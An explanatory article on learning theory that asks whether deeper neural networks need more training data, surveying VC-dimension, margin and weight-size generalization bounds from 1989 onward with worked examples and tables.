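# Network depth and sample complexity: do deeper neural networks need more training data?

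## What it means for a deeper network to need more data

A neural network computes an output, such as the label "car" or "bicycle", from an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs approximately match the labels people have given to a set of examples. The network's depth is its number of layers, which is around 150 in some well-known image classifiers. The sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a low error rate on new data with high probability.

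The question of whether a deeper network needs more examples can be read in at least three ways. A theorist may ask whether the number of examples that guarantees a low error, for every network of a certain shape, grows with the number of layers. Someone interested in the data may ask whether a task takes more examples when the task itself has more layers of structure, as when edges make up shapes and shapes make up objects. An engineer with a fixed dataset may ask whether adding layers to the model will increase its error on new data. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

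### Depth and width in a small example

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, write a network as a composition of L maps, each of which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, with a nonlinear function between consecutive maps. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, count only the hidden layers, those between input and output, which gives L − 1. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, count all L layers plus the input, which gives L + 1. From here on, L is the number of layers of weights, whichever convention the source uses. Width is the number of units (single computed numbers) in a layer, W is the number of weights, including the constants in the added vectors, and m is the number of training examples.

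In an example small enough to work by hand, a temperature reading x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person is comfortable when x is between 1/4 and 3/4 and uncomfortable otherwise. The network has to predict from x whether the person is comfortable.

With L = 1, the network computes wx + b and predicts "comfortable" when the result is positive. This rule can change its answer only once between 0 and 1. At best, it switches at 1/4 and is wrong on the whole top quarter, so its error is at least 25% no matter how much data it is trained on.

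With L = 2 and two hidden units, the network can compute the tent function t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2). The function max(0, x), called the ReLU, is the most common nonlinearity in deep learning. The tent rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, so t(x) − 1/2 is positive exactly when x is between 1/4 and 3/4, and the error is zero. With L = 3, the network can apply the tent to its own output, which gives two comfortable zones instead of one. Each further layer of two units doubles the number of zones again. The network has 2 weights at L = 1, 7 at L = 2 and 13 at L = 3.

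Suppose there are ten training readings: 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20 (uncomfortable), 0.31, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.69 (comfortable), 0.81 and 0.93 (uncomfortable). A one-layer network that cuts at 1/4 gets the last two wrong, so its training error is 20%. Its error on new readings is 25%, and the generalization gap is the difference, 5 percentage points. Test error is the error on a fresh set of readings, which estimates the error on all new data.

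### Where the error comes from

Some error may be unavoidable, because the labels themselves are partly random. Jiao and colleagues split the rest into three. Approximation error is what remains for the best network in the class, with unlimited data. Estimation error, which they call statistical error, comes from choosing the network on a finite sample. Optimization error is what the training algorithm leaves on the table by stopping short of the best fit to the sample. Their inequality reads:

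excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × (largest gap between true and training error in the class) + optimization error

The inequality is stated for the average over samples. The 2 is there because the same sample can make a bad network look good and the best network look bad. The inequality also relies on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and true error are close for every network in the class at the same time.

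In the temperature example, going from one layer to two reduces the approximation error from 25% to zero. For some functions, depth helps much more. Bandeira and colleagues give the example of the product of d inputs, x₁x₂···x_d. To approximate it, a shallow network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with d, while a deep network needs only a number proportional to d.

The ten readings leave room for estimation error because they only place the start of comfort between 0.20 and 0.31 and its end between 0.69 and 0.81. A two-layer network fits all ten readings with any cuts in those ranges, so its true error can be anything from zero to 12%.

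Suppose also that someone mislabeled the reading at 0.50 as uncomfortable. A two-layer network of width 2 can change its answer at most twice along the line, so it can't fit the mistake, and its best fit keeps the comfortable zone whole. A three-layer network can fit it by cutting a slot out of the middle of the zone. If the slot runs from 0.46 to 0.54, halfway to the neighboring readings, training error drops to zero but true error rises by 8 percentage points. Two layers could already approximate the true zone as well as three, so the extra layer only made the network less accurate here.

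Optimization error can also rise with depth. Petersen and Zech point out that repeated composition with a nonlinear function typically makes the training error a non-convex function of the weights, with many valleys, so adjusting the weights downhill step by step is not, in general, guaranteed to reach the lowest valley. In the tent network, a misplaced fold in an early layer shifts everything that later layers build on it.

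Petersen and Zech also put the trade-off between approximation and estimation into one formula. If training finds the best fit, the excess error is at most of the order of

√((W log m + L·W log W) / m) + W^(−r),

where r is larger for smoother target functions. More weights shrink the second term and swell the first. Depth appears explicitly only in the first term, the estimation part, where it costs data. Any benefit from depth has to come through a better r, or through needing fewer weights to begin with.

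### Ways to measure how rich a class is

Estimation error depends on how many different things the networks in a class can do, and theorists have several yardsticks for that.

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. One-layer networks on the temperature line have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but they can't give three points alternating labels, because that requires changing the answer twice and they can change it only once. Two-layer networks of width 2 have VC dimension 3. The VC dimension matches the number of weights for straight-line rules, but not in general. Petersen and Zech give a class with a single weight w, the sign of sin(wx), whose VC dimension is infinite.

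Margin is how far the output lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For t(x) − 1/2, the margin is 0.5 at x = 0.50 and only 0.02 at x = 0.26, though both inputs get the right label.

The fat-shattering dimension adds a margin to the VC dimension. At margin γ, it is the largest number of points that a class can label in every way while keeping each output at least γ above or below a reference level for that point. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) shows that for functions whose slope never exceeds 1, this dimension is exactly the largest number of points that fit into the space at least 2γ apart. On the line from 0 to 1 with γ = 0.1, that makes six points. The ordinary VC dimension of the same functions is infinite, since tiny wiggles can produce any labeling. Requiring a margin can therefore make an otherwise unlearnable class easy to learn. *Relative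 Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) guarantees that the true error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below some chosen ρ, plus terms that grow with the fat-shattering dimension at scale ρ/16 and shrink as the number of training examples, m, grows.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. To calculate it, we attach a random plus or minus sign to each training input, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average the agreement over many draws of the signs. A class with only one function scores 0, and a class of plus-or-minus-one functions that can match any pattern of signs scores 1. Bandeira and colleagues explain that the random signs come from splitting a sample at random into two halves and using the error on one half to predict the error on the other. The difference between the two errors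 is a sum of individual errors with random signs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most twice the Rademacher complexity plus √(ln(1/δ)/2m).

Two further quantities measure the size of a weight matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 4. For the 100-by-100 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the norms are 10 and 1, so the choice between them can matter a lot. Multiplying the last layer of a network by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so a margin means little unless the size of the weights is limited. Stretching also compounds with depth. Ten layers of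 spectral norm 2, with ReLUs between them, can increase the distance between two nearby inputs by a factor of up to 1,024.

### Enough examples, and too few

An upper bound on sample complexity gives a number of examples that is enough, while a lower bound gives a number below which any method fails in some case. Petersen and Zech give one of each for a class of VC dimension k. Their upper bound holds for every data distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true error is at most √(2k·log(em/k)/m) + √(log(1/δ)/2m) for every classifier in the class, where m is the number of training examples. Their lower bound says that for every learning method and every m, there is some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the method's error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by more than √(k/320m).

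For the two-layer temperature network with k = 3, a thousand readings and δ = 0.05, the upper bound guarantees a gap of at most 24 percentage points, while the lower bound only rules out a guarantee better than about 0.3 points. With ten readings, the upper bound is more than 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. Theorists call a guarantee vacuous when it permits an error no better than guessing. The network in the example had an error of at most 12% on those same ten readings (before the mislabeling), so a vacuous bound is not evidence that a network has failed.

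An upper bound is easy to mistake for proof that a deep network needs more data. Petersen and Zech plot several famous image classifiers, all with more weights than the 1.2 million images in the training set, the largest by a factor of about 1,000. Their trade-off formula suggests that learning should be impossible for some of these, but they stress that it doesn't prove this because it is only an upper bound. A lower bound can show that the method fails on some distribution, but that distribution may look nothing like photographs or any data that anyone has.

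### From a gap to a number of examples

Many results on depth bound the generalization gap, and such a bound can be converted into a number of training examples. If the gap with m examples is at most C/√m, then it is at most ε once m ≥ C²/ε². For a fixed ε, this sufficient sample size grows as the square of C.

For linear classifiers with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most R, Bandeira and colleagues prove a margin bound whose main term is 2BR/(γ√m), so C = 2BR/γ. With B = R = 1, a margin of 0.1 and a target gap of 0.1, C is 20, and reducing the main term to the target gap takes 40,000 examples. The main term doesn't depend on the number of weights. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) states the general form for linear classifiers, which is that a sample size of order B²/(γ²ε²) is sufficient, where B² is here the average squared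 length of the inputs.

The required sample size grows with the square of C, which makes a large difference when C depends on depth. If C grows as √L, the sample size grows in proportion to L, which is mild. If C doubles with every layer, each extra layer multiplies the sample size by four, and ten extra layers multiply it by about a million.

The conversion does not cover the case where some function in the class fits the data perfectly with margin γ. Ashlagi and colleagues show that in this case, if the class is closed under averaging and change of sign, a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is necessary and sufficient, where d is the fat-shattering dimension. Halving the error then takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

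### One example, three answers

Guarantees require more data for deeper networks. Petersen and Zech quote an upper bound on the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers that is on the order of W·L·log W + W·L². In the temperature example, each layer after the second adds six weights, so this bound grows roughly as the cube of the depth. The number of examples needed for the guarantee grows with the bound.

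The guarantee worsened with each added layer, but the engineer sees the error fall in one case and rise in the other. On the ten correctly labeled readings, adding a second layer reduced the error from at least 25% to at most 12%. With one reading mislabeled, adding a third layer increased it.

In a layered task, suppose the true rule comes from applying the tent k times, which gives 2^(k−1) separate comfortable zones. Someone who knows this, and knows that k is at most 20, has only twenty rules to choose from. By Petersen and Zech's bound for finite classes, 335 readings are enough to bring training error and true error within 0.1 of each other for all twenty rules, with probability 95%. If k can go up to 40, 369 readings are enough, which is 34 more for twenty additional layers of structure.

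A learner who allows the zones to begin and end anywhere needs far more data. At k = 20 the rule has more than a million boundaries, and finding them takes on the order of a million readings, because the learner can only guess about a stretch with no reading in it. The task is equally deep in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the learner may assume about it. The first guarantees for neural networks, in 1989, made no such assumptions and were based on the number of weights.

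## Bounds that count weights, from 1989

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, asked how large a network can be when trained on m examples. Their networks consist of threshold units, which output +1 when the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. A network has N units and W weights, including thresholds. The examples may come from any distribution, the labels may be partly random, and the training method doesn't matter.

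Suppose someone has at least

m = (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε)

examples and finds weights that classify all but a fraction ε/2 of them correctly. Then, with confidence of at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W), the network is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. For a target of 10% error, the training error therefore has to be 5% or less, and whether training can get it that low is a separate problem. Because the condition ties the training error to the target, the sample size grows as 1/ε, where the general conversion from a gap to a sample size gives 1/ε².

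The proof works by counting the labelings a network can produce. On m points, a single threshold unit with k weights can produce at most (em/k)^k different labelings. Each of the first unit's labelings fixes the inputs to the next unit, which can again produce only a limited number, so the whole network can produce at most the product of these limits. That product is no more than (Nem/W)^W. Shattering m points (labeling them in every possible way) takes 2^m labelings, which is more than the network can produce once m reaches 2W·log₂(eN). The VC dimension is therefore below this value.

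The depth L does not appear in these formulas. Two networks with the same W and N get the same guarantee whether they have one hidden layer or twenty. Extra layers increase the data requirement in these bounds only by adding weights and units, and the number of units appears only inside the logarithm.

Baum and Haussler also proved a lower bound for fully connected networks with one hidden layer (L = 2). With n inputs and k hidden units, the VC dimension is at least 2⌊k/2⌋n, which is close to W for large networks. If a learning method uses fewer than (2⌊k/2⌋n − 1)/(32ε) examples, there is a distribution that the network could classify perfectly but on which the method has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error above ε.

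A network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output has 221 weights. For 10% error, the upper bound is about 578,000 examples, while the lower bound only rules out 62 or fewer. Without the constants and the logarithm, both become W/ε, or ten examples per weight at 10% error, which is 2,210 for this network. Neither theorem implies this rule of thumb, but the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested it, and Baum and Haussler thought that it worked fairly well in practice. They considered the constant 32 an overestimate.

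They also looked at training methods that set as many weights as possible to zero. W and N then need to count only the weights and units still in use, and the size of the original network affects the bound only through the logarithm. So a large network doesn't necessarily need a lot of training data if most of its weights end up at zero.

### Threshold units and ReLUs

In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, Maass (1994) proved that the logarithm in the VC dimension bound is necessary for networks of any depth of three or more. Many researchers had expected a better proof to remove it, because a single threshold unit has a VC dimension equal to its number of weights, and it was hard to imagine that a network's VC dimension could exceed the sum of its units'. Maass's three-layer network has at most 17n² connections and shatters n²·log₂ n points. The weights that matter are whole numbers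 from 1 to n, and the network uses a constant fraction of the bits needed to write them.

With the constants in the construction, the VC dimension overtakes the number of connections only at about 275 billion connections. The W log W upper bound holds for any number of layers L, and three layers are enough to reach it, up to a constant. So rearranging the same number of threshold units and weights from 3 layers into 300 can't make the bound any worse.

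This changes when units can output more than two values. A piecewise polynomial unit, such as the ReLU with its two straight pieces, follows one polynomial on each of a few intervals. For such units, Goldberg and Jerrum had an upper bound of order W², and Koiran and Sontag had found a network that reached it, but its number of layers grew with W. In *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (1998), Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov proved an upper bound that includes depth, of order WL log W + WL², the one that Petersen and Zech quote. They also showed that some networks have a VC dimension of at least ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋. If L is fixed, the upper bound is of order W log W, as with threshold units.

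Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, removed the L² term for ReLUs and other piecewise linear units. The largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between

c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W

for some constants c and C. Unless L is nearly as large as W, the two sides grow at the same rate. With the number of weights held fixed, the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly in proportion to its depth. If each new layer also brings its own weights, as in the temperature example, the bound grows roughly as the square of the depth instead of the cube.

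### Counting regions

The upper bound comes from treating the examples as fixed and the weights as variables. A small network from the same paper computes w₃·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₂x). For a fixed positive x, the output is w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x if w₁ and w₂ are both positive. If only one is positive, the output is only that weight's term, and if neither is, the output is zero. The signs of w₁ and w₂ therefore divide the space of possible weights into four regions, and in each region the output is a fixed polynomial in the weights.

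With m examples and L layers, the argument runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, the sum entering each unit on each example is a linear function of the weights. The places where these sums change sign cut the space of weights into regions.
2. Within a region, every first-layer ReLU is either off or passes its sum on unchanged, so the sums entering the second layer are fixed polynomials of degree 2. Their sign changes cut each region into smaller ones.
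3. Each further layer cuts the regions again and raises the degree by one. After the last hidden layer, the output on every example is a fixed polynomial of degree at most L within each region.

A classical theorem, due to Warren, limits how many patterns of signs a set of polynomials can produce. By this theorem, layer i multiplies the number of regions by at most

2·(2e·m·kᵢ·i / Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ is the number of weights in layers 1 to i. A last factor of the same form covers the sign of the output. To shatter m points, the network needs 2^m labelings, so 2^m can't exceed the product of these L factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and m can be at most about (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L) times a logarithm. If the weights are spread evenly over the layers, the sum is about WL/2.

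A weight in the first layer appears in every term of this sum, so it counts L times, while a weight in the last layer counts once. In a threshold network, each weight counts once, whatever its layer. Within a region, every threshold unit has a constant output, so the sums entering the next layer depend only on that layer's own weights.

The L² term in the 1998 bound came from the degree of the polynomials. That proof allowed the degree to double with every layer, and the logarithm of 2^L contributes another factor of L. The 2017 proof uses the fact that a ReLU network's degree rises by only one per layer. For units with curved pieces, such as the square of a ReLU, the degree can grow exponentially, so the L² term remains.

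The lower bound comes from a network that stores a table of arbitrary yes-or-no answers in its weights. Each row of the table becomes one weight, with the row's answers as its binary digits. The input specifies a row and a column. The first layer selects the weight for that row, and the later layers extract its digits a block at a time until they reach the specified column. Since the table can contain any answers, the network shatters as many points as the table has cells. With more layers, the network can extract more digits from each weight, so depth raises the VC dimension even when the number of weights stays the same.

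### A million weights in 10 layers and in 100

A network with 333 inputs and nine hidden layers of 333 units has about a million weights and L = 10. One with 100 inputs and 99 hidden layers of 100 units has about as many weights and L = 100. The journal version by Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019) and the two earlier upper bounds include explicit constants, which give numerical limits on the VC dimension. The last row is for the table-storing network, which has at most a million weights and at most L layers, but most of its weights are in the first layer.

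| Bound on the VC dimension | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold units, upper bound of 1989 | 26 million | 29 million |
| ReLUs, upper bound of 1998 | 950 million | 28 billion |
| ReLUs, upper bound of 2019 | 128 million | 1.4 billion |
| ReLUs, table-storing network, lower bound | 11 million | 138 million |

For threshold units, the tenfold increase in depth barely raises the bound, and the small rise comes from the larger number of units. For ReLUs, the 2019 bound rises by a factor of about 11. The general bound from Petersen and Zech guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training error and true error when the number of examples is about 1,700 times the VC dimension. For ReLUs, that is around 220 billion examples at 10 layers and 2.3 trillion at 100.

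Some of this growth is real, since the lower bound grows too. Petersen and Zech's lower bound on the error implies that no learning method can be guaranteed to come within 10 points of the best table-storing network, on every distribution, with fewer than about 3.4 million examples at 10 layers or 43 million at 100. But the hard case is a table of arbitrary answers, where seeing one cell doesn't help predict the others, and few real tasks are like this.

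The table-storing network also needs very precise weights. At 100 layers, it has to read 152 binary digits from a single weight. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, a million weights have at most 2^(32 million) possible settings, so the network's VC dimension can't exceed 32 million at any depth. That is lower than the 2019 bound for 10 layers. So the bounds in these theorems grow with depth partly because they assume that weights are real numbers with unlimited digits.

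Theorists still rely on these results. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes the WL log W bound as the standard to improve on. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses older bounds of order W² and L²W log W to show how large a network must be to approximate every function in a rich enough class. Such a network can also label a fine grid of points in every possible way, so it needs enough weights for its VC dimension to be at least the number of points in the grid. This argument doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

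### More weights than examples

Petersen and Zech's upper bound is vacuous below about 37 examples per unit of VC dimension. The VC dimension of a large network is often about as large as the number of weights, W, or larger. If such a network has fewer training examples than weights, the bound is already vacuous, and adding layers only increases it.

Better constants wouldn't solve this, because the bounds have to hold for every data distribution. If a network can shatter a set of points twice as large as the training set, one such distribution draws only from those points, with labels chosen by coin flips. The network can then fit every training example and still do no better than chance on the points it hasn't seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about modern networks, many of which can fit arbitrary labels yet do well on natural data. Jeon and Van Roy, in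 *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning*, describe weight-counting bounds as potentially useful for deep, narrow networks but vacuous once the width is unrestricted.

Networks with more weights than training examples already worked in the 1990s. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, trained networks to recognize ten people from 50 photographs, five of each person. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or 364 per training image. By the rule of ten examples per weight, even the smallest would have needed 78,100 images. The largest network had the lowest error on 50 other photographs of the same people, and training all the networks for twice as long made little difference.

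Lawrence and colleagues saw a similar pattern on artificial data generated by a network with 10 hidden units. With 2,000 training examples, networks with 40 hidden units did best on average, although 10 would have been enough to represent the rule exactly. All of the networks could have reached zero training error, but none did. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that the larger networks did better because the extra weights helped them avoid getting stuck during training. In the terms used earlier, the larger networks had less optimization error. They expected the advantage to disappear if the small networks could be trained perfectly, and they warned against concluding that oversized networks are always better.

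These experiments varied the width and kept L at 2, so they are evidence against counting weights, not evidence about depth. The face result is based on only 50 test images, but Caruana, Lawrence and Giles reported a similar result in 2000. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, they found that networks with far more hidden units than they needed generalized well if training stopped early.

Lawrence and colleagues thought that VC bounds were probably too conservative because they hold for any distribution and any training algorithm. A tighter guarantee has to use some other property of the data or the trained network. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), Bartlett noted that networks often succeed with far fewer examples than weights, and he replaced the number of weights in the bound with their size.

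## Bartlett's bound on the size of the weights, 1996 to 1998

Bartlett sought to explain why networks with more weights than training examples could still do well. He presented his result at the NIPS conference in Denver in December 1996, though later papers often cite it as 1997. A longer version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in 1998.

Another paper from the same conference, *MLP Can Provably Generalize Much Better than VC-bounds Indicate*, addressed the puzzle by considering the inputs. The VC dimension depends on the set of points that is easiest for the network to shatter, and other sets can be much harder. Even when a network's VC dimension is of order W², there is some chance of drawing a set of only 2W + 2 points that the network can't shatter. Bartlett instead looked at the network's outputs and the size of its weights.

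### Counting only the clear answers

The VC dimension depends only on the sign of a network's output. But the output is a real number, and training usually minimizes the squared difference between it and a target of +1 or −1. This pushes the outputs away from zero, so a network with a small squared error gives most training examples a sizable margin.

Suppose the average squared error on the training set is 0.04. If an example has the wrong sign or a margin below 0.5, the network's output is at least 0.5 away from the target, so the squared error on that example is at least 0.25. At most 0.04/0.25, or 16%, of the examples can be like this. For a margin of 0.2, the limit is about 6%.

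Bartlett's Theorem 1 turns these margins into a guarantee. Someone chooses a margin γ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true error < (share of training examples not classified correctly with margin γ) + √((2/m)·(d·ln(50em/d)·log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))),

where d is the fat-shattering dimension of the class at margin γ/16. The choice of γ involves a trade-off. A larger margin makes d smaller, but more training examples then fall short of the margin and count as errors. The full version of the paper also covers a margin chosen after seeing the data.

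The proof first clips every output to the range from −γ to γ, because margins larger than γ don't improve the bound. On any 2m points, a finite list of functions can then approximate every clipped function in the class to within γ/2. If a function misclassifies a new point, its clipped output differs from the target value, γ or −γ, by at least γ, so the output of its approximation on the list differs from the target by at least γ/2. The proof therefore only has to bound the errors of the functions on the list. The length of the list depends on the fat-shattering dimension, not on the number of weights.

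Two-layer networks with any number of hidden units but a limit on the size of the weights have infinite VC dimension, so by the VC lower bounds, no method can learn this class on every distribution. Yet the class has a finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin. Theorem 1 doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because it doesn't guarantee a low error. If the labels are coin flips, a network with small weights can't give many examples the right sign with a large margin, so the first term is large and the bound is weak. The theorem helps only when training has found a network with small weights that fits the data with a large margin.

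The constants are large. If d is 64 and the second term has to be at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 7 million examples. Without the constants and logarithms, it would require d/ε², or 6,400.

### From one layer to the next

Applying Theorem 1 to a network requires the network's fat-shattering dimension. Bartlett considered sigmoid units, which pass a weighted sum through a function with limited range and slope, typically an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flattens out at both ends. The important quantity is the sum of the magnitudes of the weights entering a unit, which is 1 for a unit with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2.

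Theorem 2 covers a single step, from a class F of simpler functions to a class H of weighted sums of them. The functions in F have outputs between −M/2 and M/2, and F contains the zero function and the negative of each of its members. A sum in H can have any number of terms, as long as the magnitudes of its weights add up to at most A. Then

fat-shattering dimension of H at γ ≤ (c·M²A²/γ²) · d · log²(MAd/γ),

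where d is now the fat-shattering dimension of F at the smaller margin γ/(32A), provided this is at least 1, and c is a constant. The number of terms in the sum doesn't appear anywhere, so a unit that combines a million simpler functions gets the same bound as one that combines ten. The cost is a factor of A²/γ² and a finer margin for the functions underneath.

The main idea is to approximate a very large sum by a small one. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1 and an allowed error of ε, the argument runs roughly as follows:

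1. Draw k functions at random from the sum, with chances proportional to the magnitudes of their weights, and average them with the right signs and scale. The individual errors are independent and partly cancel, so the typical error is at most A/√k. Some draw must do at least as well as the typical one. With k = (2A/ε)², the error is at most ε/2.
2. Replace each of the k functions with the nearest one on a finite list for F. The weights can multiply the errors on this list by up to A, so the list has to be accurate to ε/(2A) to keep the added error within ε/2.
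3. Count the combinations. If the list for F has N entries, there are at most N^k ways to choose k of them, so the logarithm of the length of the list for H is about k times the logarithm for F.

With A = 1 and ε = 0.1, k is 400, however many terms the original sum had. The approximation result is due to Maurey, and Bartlett took it from Andrew Barron. The error is the root mean square over the training inputs, so the small sum can be far off on a few of them. The logarithm of the list's length and the fat-shattering dimension determine each other up to constants and logarithmic factors, so the count gives a bound on the dimension.

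### Why the exponent is quadratic

For a two-layer network, the argument needs two such steps. The simplest functions are the inputs themselves. A class of n functions, each returning one of the n inputs, has a fat-shattering dimension of at most log n at any margin, because n functions can produce at most n labelings.

If the inputs lie between −B and B, the first step gives the hidden units a dimension of order B²A²·log n/γ² at margin γ. The second step uses this dimension at a margin smaller by a factor of about A, which turns A² into A⁴, and multiplies it by A²/γ². The final bound is of order B²A⁶·log n/γ⁴, leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors.

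With a third layer, the margin at the bottom shrinks once more. Counting from the output downward, the top layer contributes A², the next one A⁴ and the one after that A⁶. For L layers the exponents add up to

2 + 4 + 6 + … + 2L = L(L + 1).

Each layer also contributes a factor of 1/γ². This gives Corollary 4, in which the sum of the weight magnitudes at every unit is at most A:

fat-shattering dimension at γ is of order B²·(cA)^(L(L+1))·log n / γ^(2L).

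The exponent is quadratic in L for two reasons. Each function in the small sum that replaces the top unit must itself be replaced by a small sum, so the numbers of terms multiply from layer to layer. This alone would make the exponent proportional to L. The sums in lower layers also need more terms, because every layer above can magnify their errors.

Anthony and Bartlett's textbook *Neural Network Learning* (2009, first published in 1999) gives a version with explicit constants, in which c is twice the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The slope matters because it can magnify errors, as the weights can, and the factor of 2 comes from splitting the allowed error in half at every layer.

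If the first-layer weights can have any size, the bound depends on the input dimension n instead of its logarithm, and is of order n·(cA)^(L(L−1))/γ^(2(L−1)). For two layers, this is A²n/γ² up to constants and logarithms. Bartlett compares it with an earlier result by Gurvits and Koiran, which has n² in place of n and applies to two-layer networks with threshold hidden units.

The growth in n is the same as for a network of linear units. Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs however many layers and units it has, so its dimension can't exceed n. A sigmoid unit with small weights stays in the nearly straight part of its curve and behaves almost like a linear unit. With more layers, larger weights or a smaller margin, the curve's departures from a straight line matter more.

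Bartlett's abstract states the result as a gap between the true error and the training estimate, of order (cA)^(L(L+1)/2)·√(log n/m). The exponent is half the one in the bound on the number of examples, because solving for the number of examples squares the factor.

In a comment after the corollary, Bartlett summarizes the sample size as roughly B²A^(L²)/ε². This simplifies the corollary's exponent from L(L + 1) to L² and leaves out the constant, the margin and the logarithm of n. At two layers the summary gives A⁴, while the corollary gives A⁶, so the corollary is better for calculations. Through a slip in wording, Bartlett also compares the true error with the proportion of training examples that the network classifies as "distinctly correct", whereas Theorem 1 requires the proportion not classified this way.

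### Two, three, five and ten layers

The smallest convenient case has cA = 2, B = 1 and γ = 1. In the textbook version, cA = 2 means that the weight magnitudes at each unit sum to 1 and the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1. The top layer then contributes a factor of 4, the next 16 and the next 64, so two layers give 4 × 16 = 64 and three give 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096. The table also includes cases where the margin is half as large or the weights are twice as large. It leaves out log n and the other logarithmic factors.

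| Layers (L) | Exponent L(L+1) | cA = 2, γ = 1 | cA = 2, γ = 1/2 | cA = 4, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 12 | 4,096 | 262,144 | 17 million |
| 5 | 30 | 10⁹ | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 110 | 10³³ | 10³⁹ | 10⁶⁶ |

These figures show how fast the bound grows, but they are far below the number of examples the theorems require. With 100 inputs and outputs between −1 and 1, the textbook's explicit bound for the first entry is about 1.4 billion instead of 64. Theorem 1 also evaluates the dimension at γ/16 instead of γ, which multiplies the bound by another factor of 256 for each layer.

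Adding a layer to a network with L − 1 layers multiplies the bound by (cA)^(2L)/γ² if the weight limit and the margin stay the same. At cA = 2 and γ = 1, the tenth layer alone multiplies it by about a million. But an extra layer may also change the weight limit or the margin. At γ = 1, a two-layer network with cA = 4 and a three-layer network with cA = 2 both have a bound of 4,096, so the guarantee doesn't get worse if the third layer allows the network to fit the data equally well with weights half as large.

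### Any width, if the weights stay small

Unlike any bound based on counting weights, this bound doesn't depend on the number of units in a layer, as long as the weight magnitudes at each unit add up to no more than A. Bartlett offered this as a plausible explanation of why large networks generalize. He argued that if a large network has small weights and a small squared error on the training examples, the size of the weights matters more than their number.

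Bartlett's bound also gave a reason for two methods that practitioners already used: weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training error, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown large. Bartlett extended the guarantee to hold for all weight limits at once. Minimizing the extended bound means minimizing a training error plus a penalty that grows with the weight limit. Weight decay and early stopping do something similar but not identical, since weight decay usually penalizes the squares of the weights and the theorem limits the sum of their magnitudes at each unit.

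Anthony and Bartlett give a method for two-layer networks that chooses the network, the weight limit and the margin together, after seeing the data. It minimizes the sum of a penalty and the share of examples that fall short of the margin. Choosing all three this way adds only a logarithmic factor to the estimation error. Anthony and Bartlett note that either this method or a similar one that penalizes the number of weights can give the smaller error, depending on the situation.

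The bound doesn't depend directly on width, but A tends to grow with width. Suppose a unit has 333 inputs, and its weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 1/√333, as is common. Their magnitudes then add up to about 15. With a slope of at most 1, cA is about 30, and (cA)^(L(L+1)) is about 700 million for two layers and more than 10¹⁶² for ten. A very wide network therefore benefits from the theorem only if most of its weights are close to zero or if all of them shrink as the width increases.

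The explanation is also only qualitative. Lawrence and colleagues' largest face-recognition network had two layers and was trained on 50 images. Even if the fat-shattering dimension at the required margin were only 64, Theorem 1 would add about 14 to the training estimate, which makes the bound vacuous because an error probability can't exceed 1. So the theorem identifies a property other than the number of weights that could explain the result, but it doesn't come close to guaranteeing the accuracy that Lawrence and colleagues measured. Bartlett's conference paper has no experiments, so others had to test whether trained networks have small enough weights.

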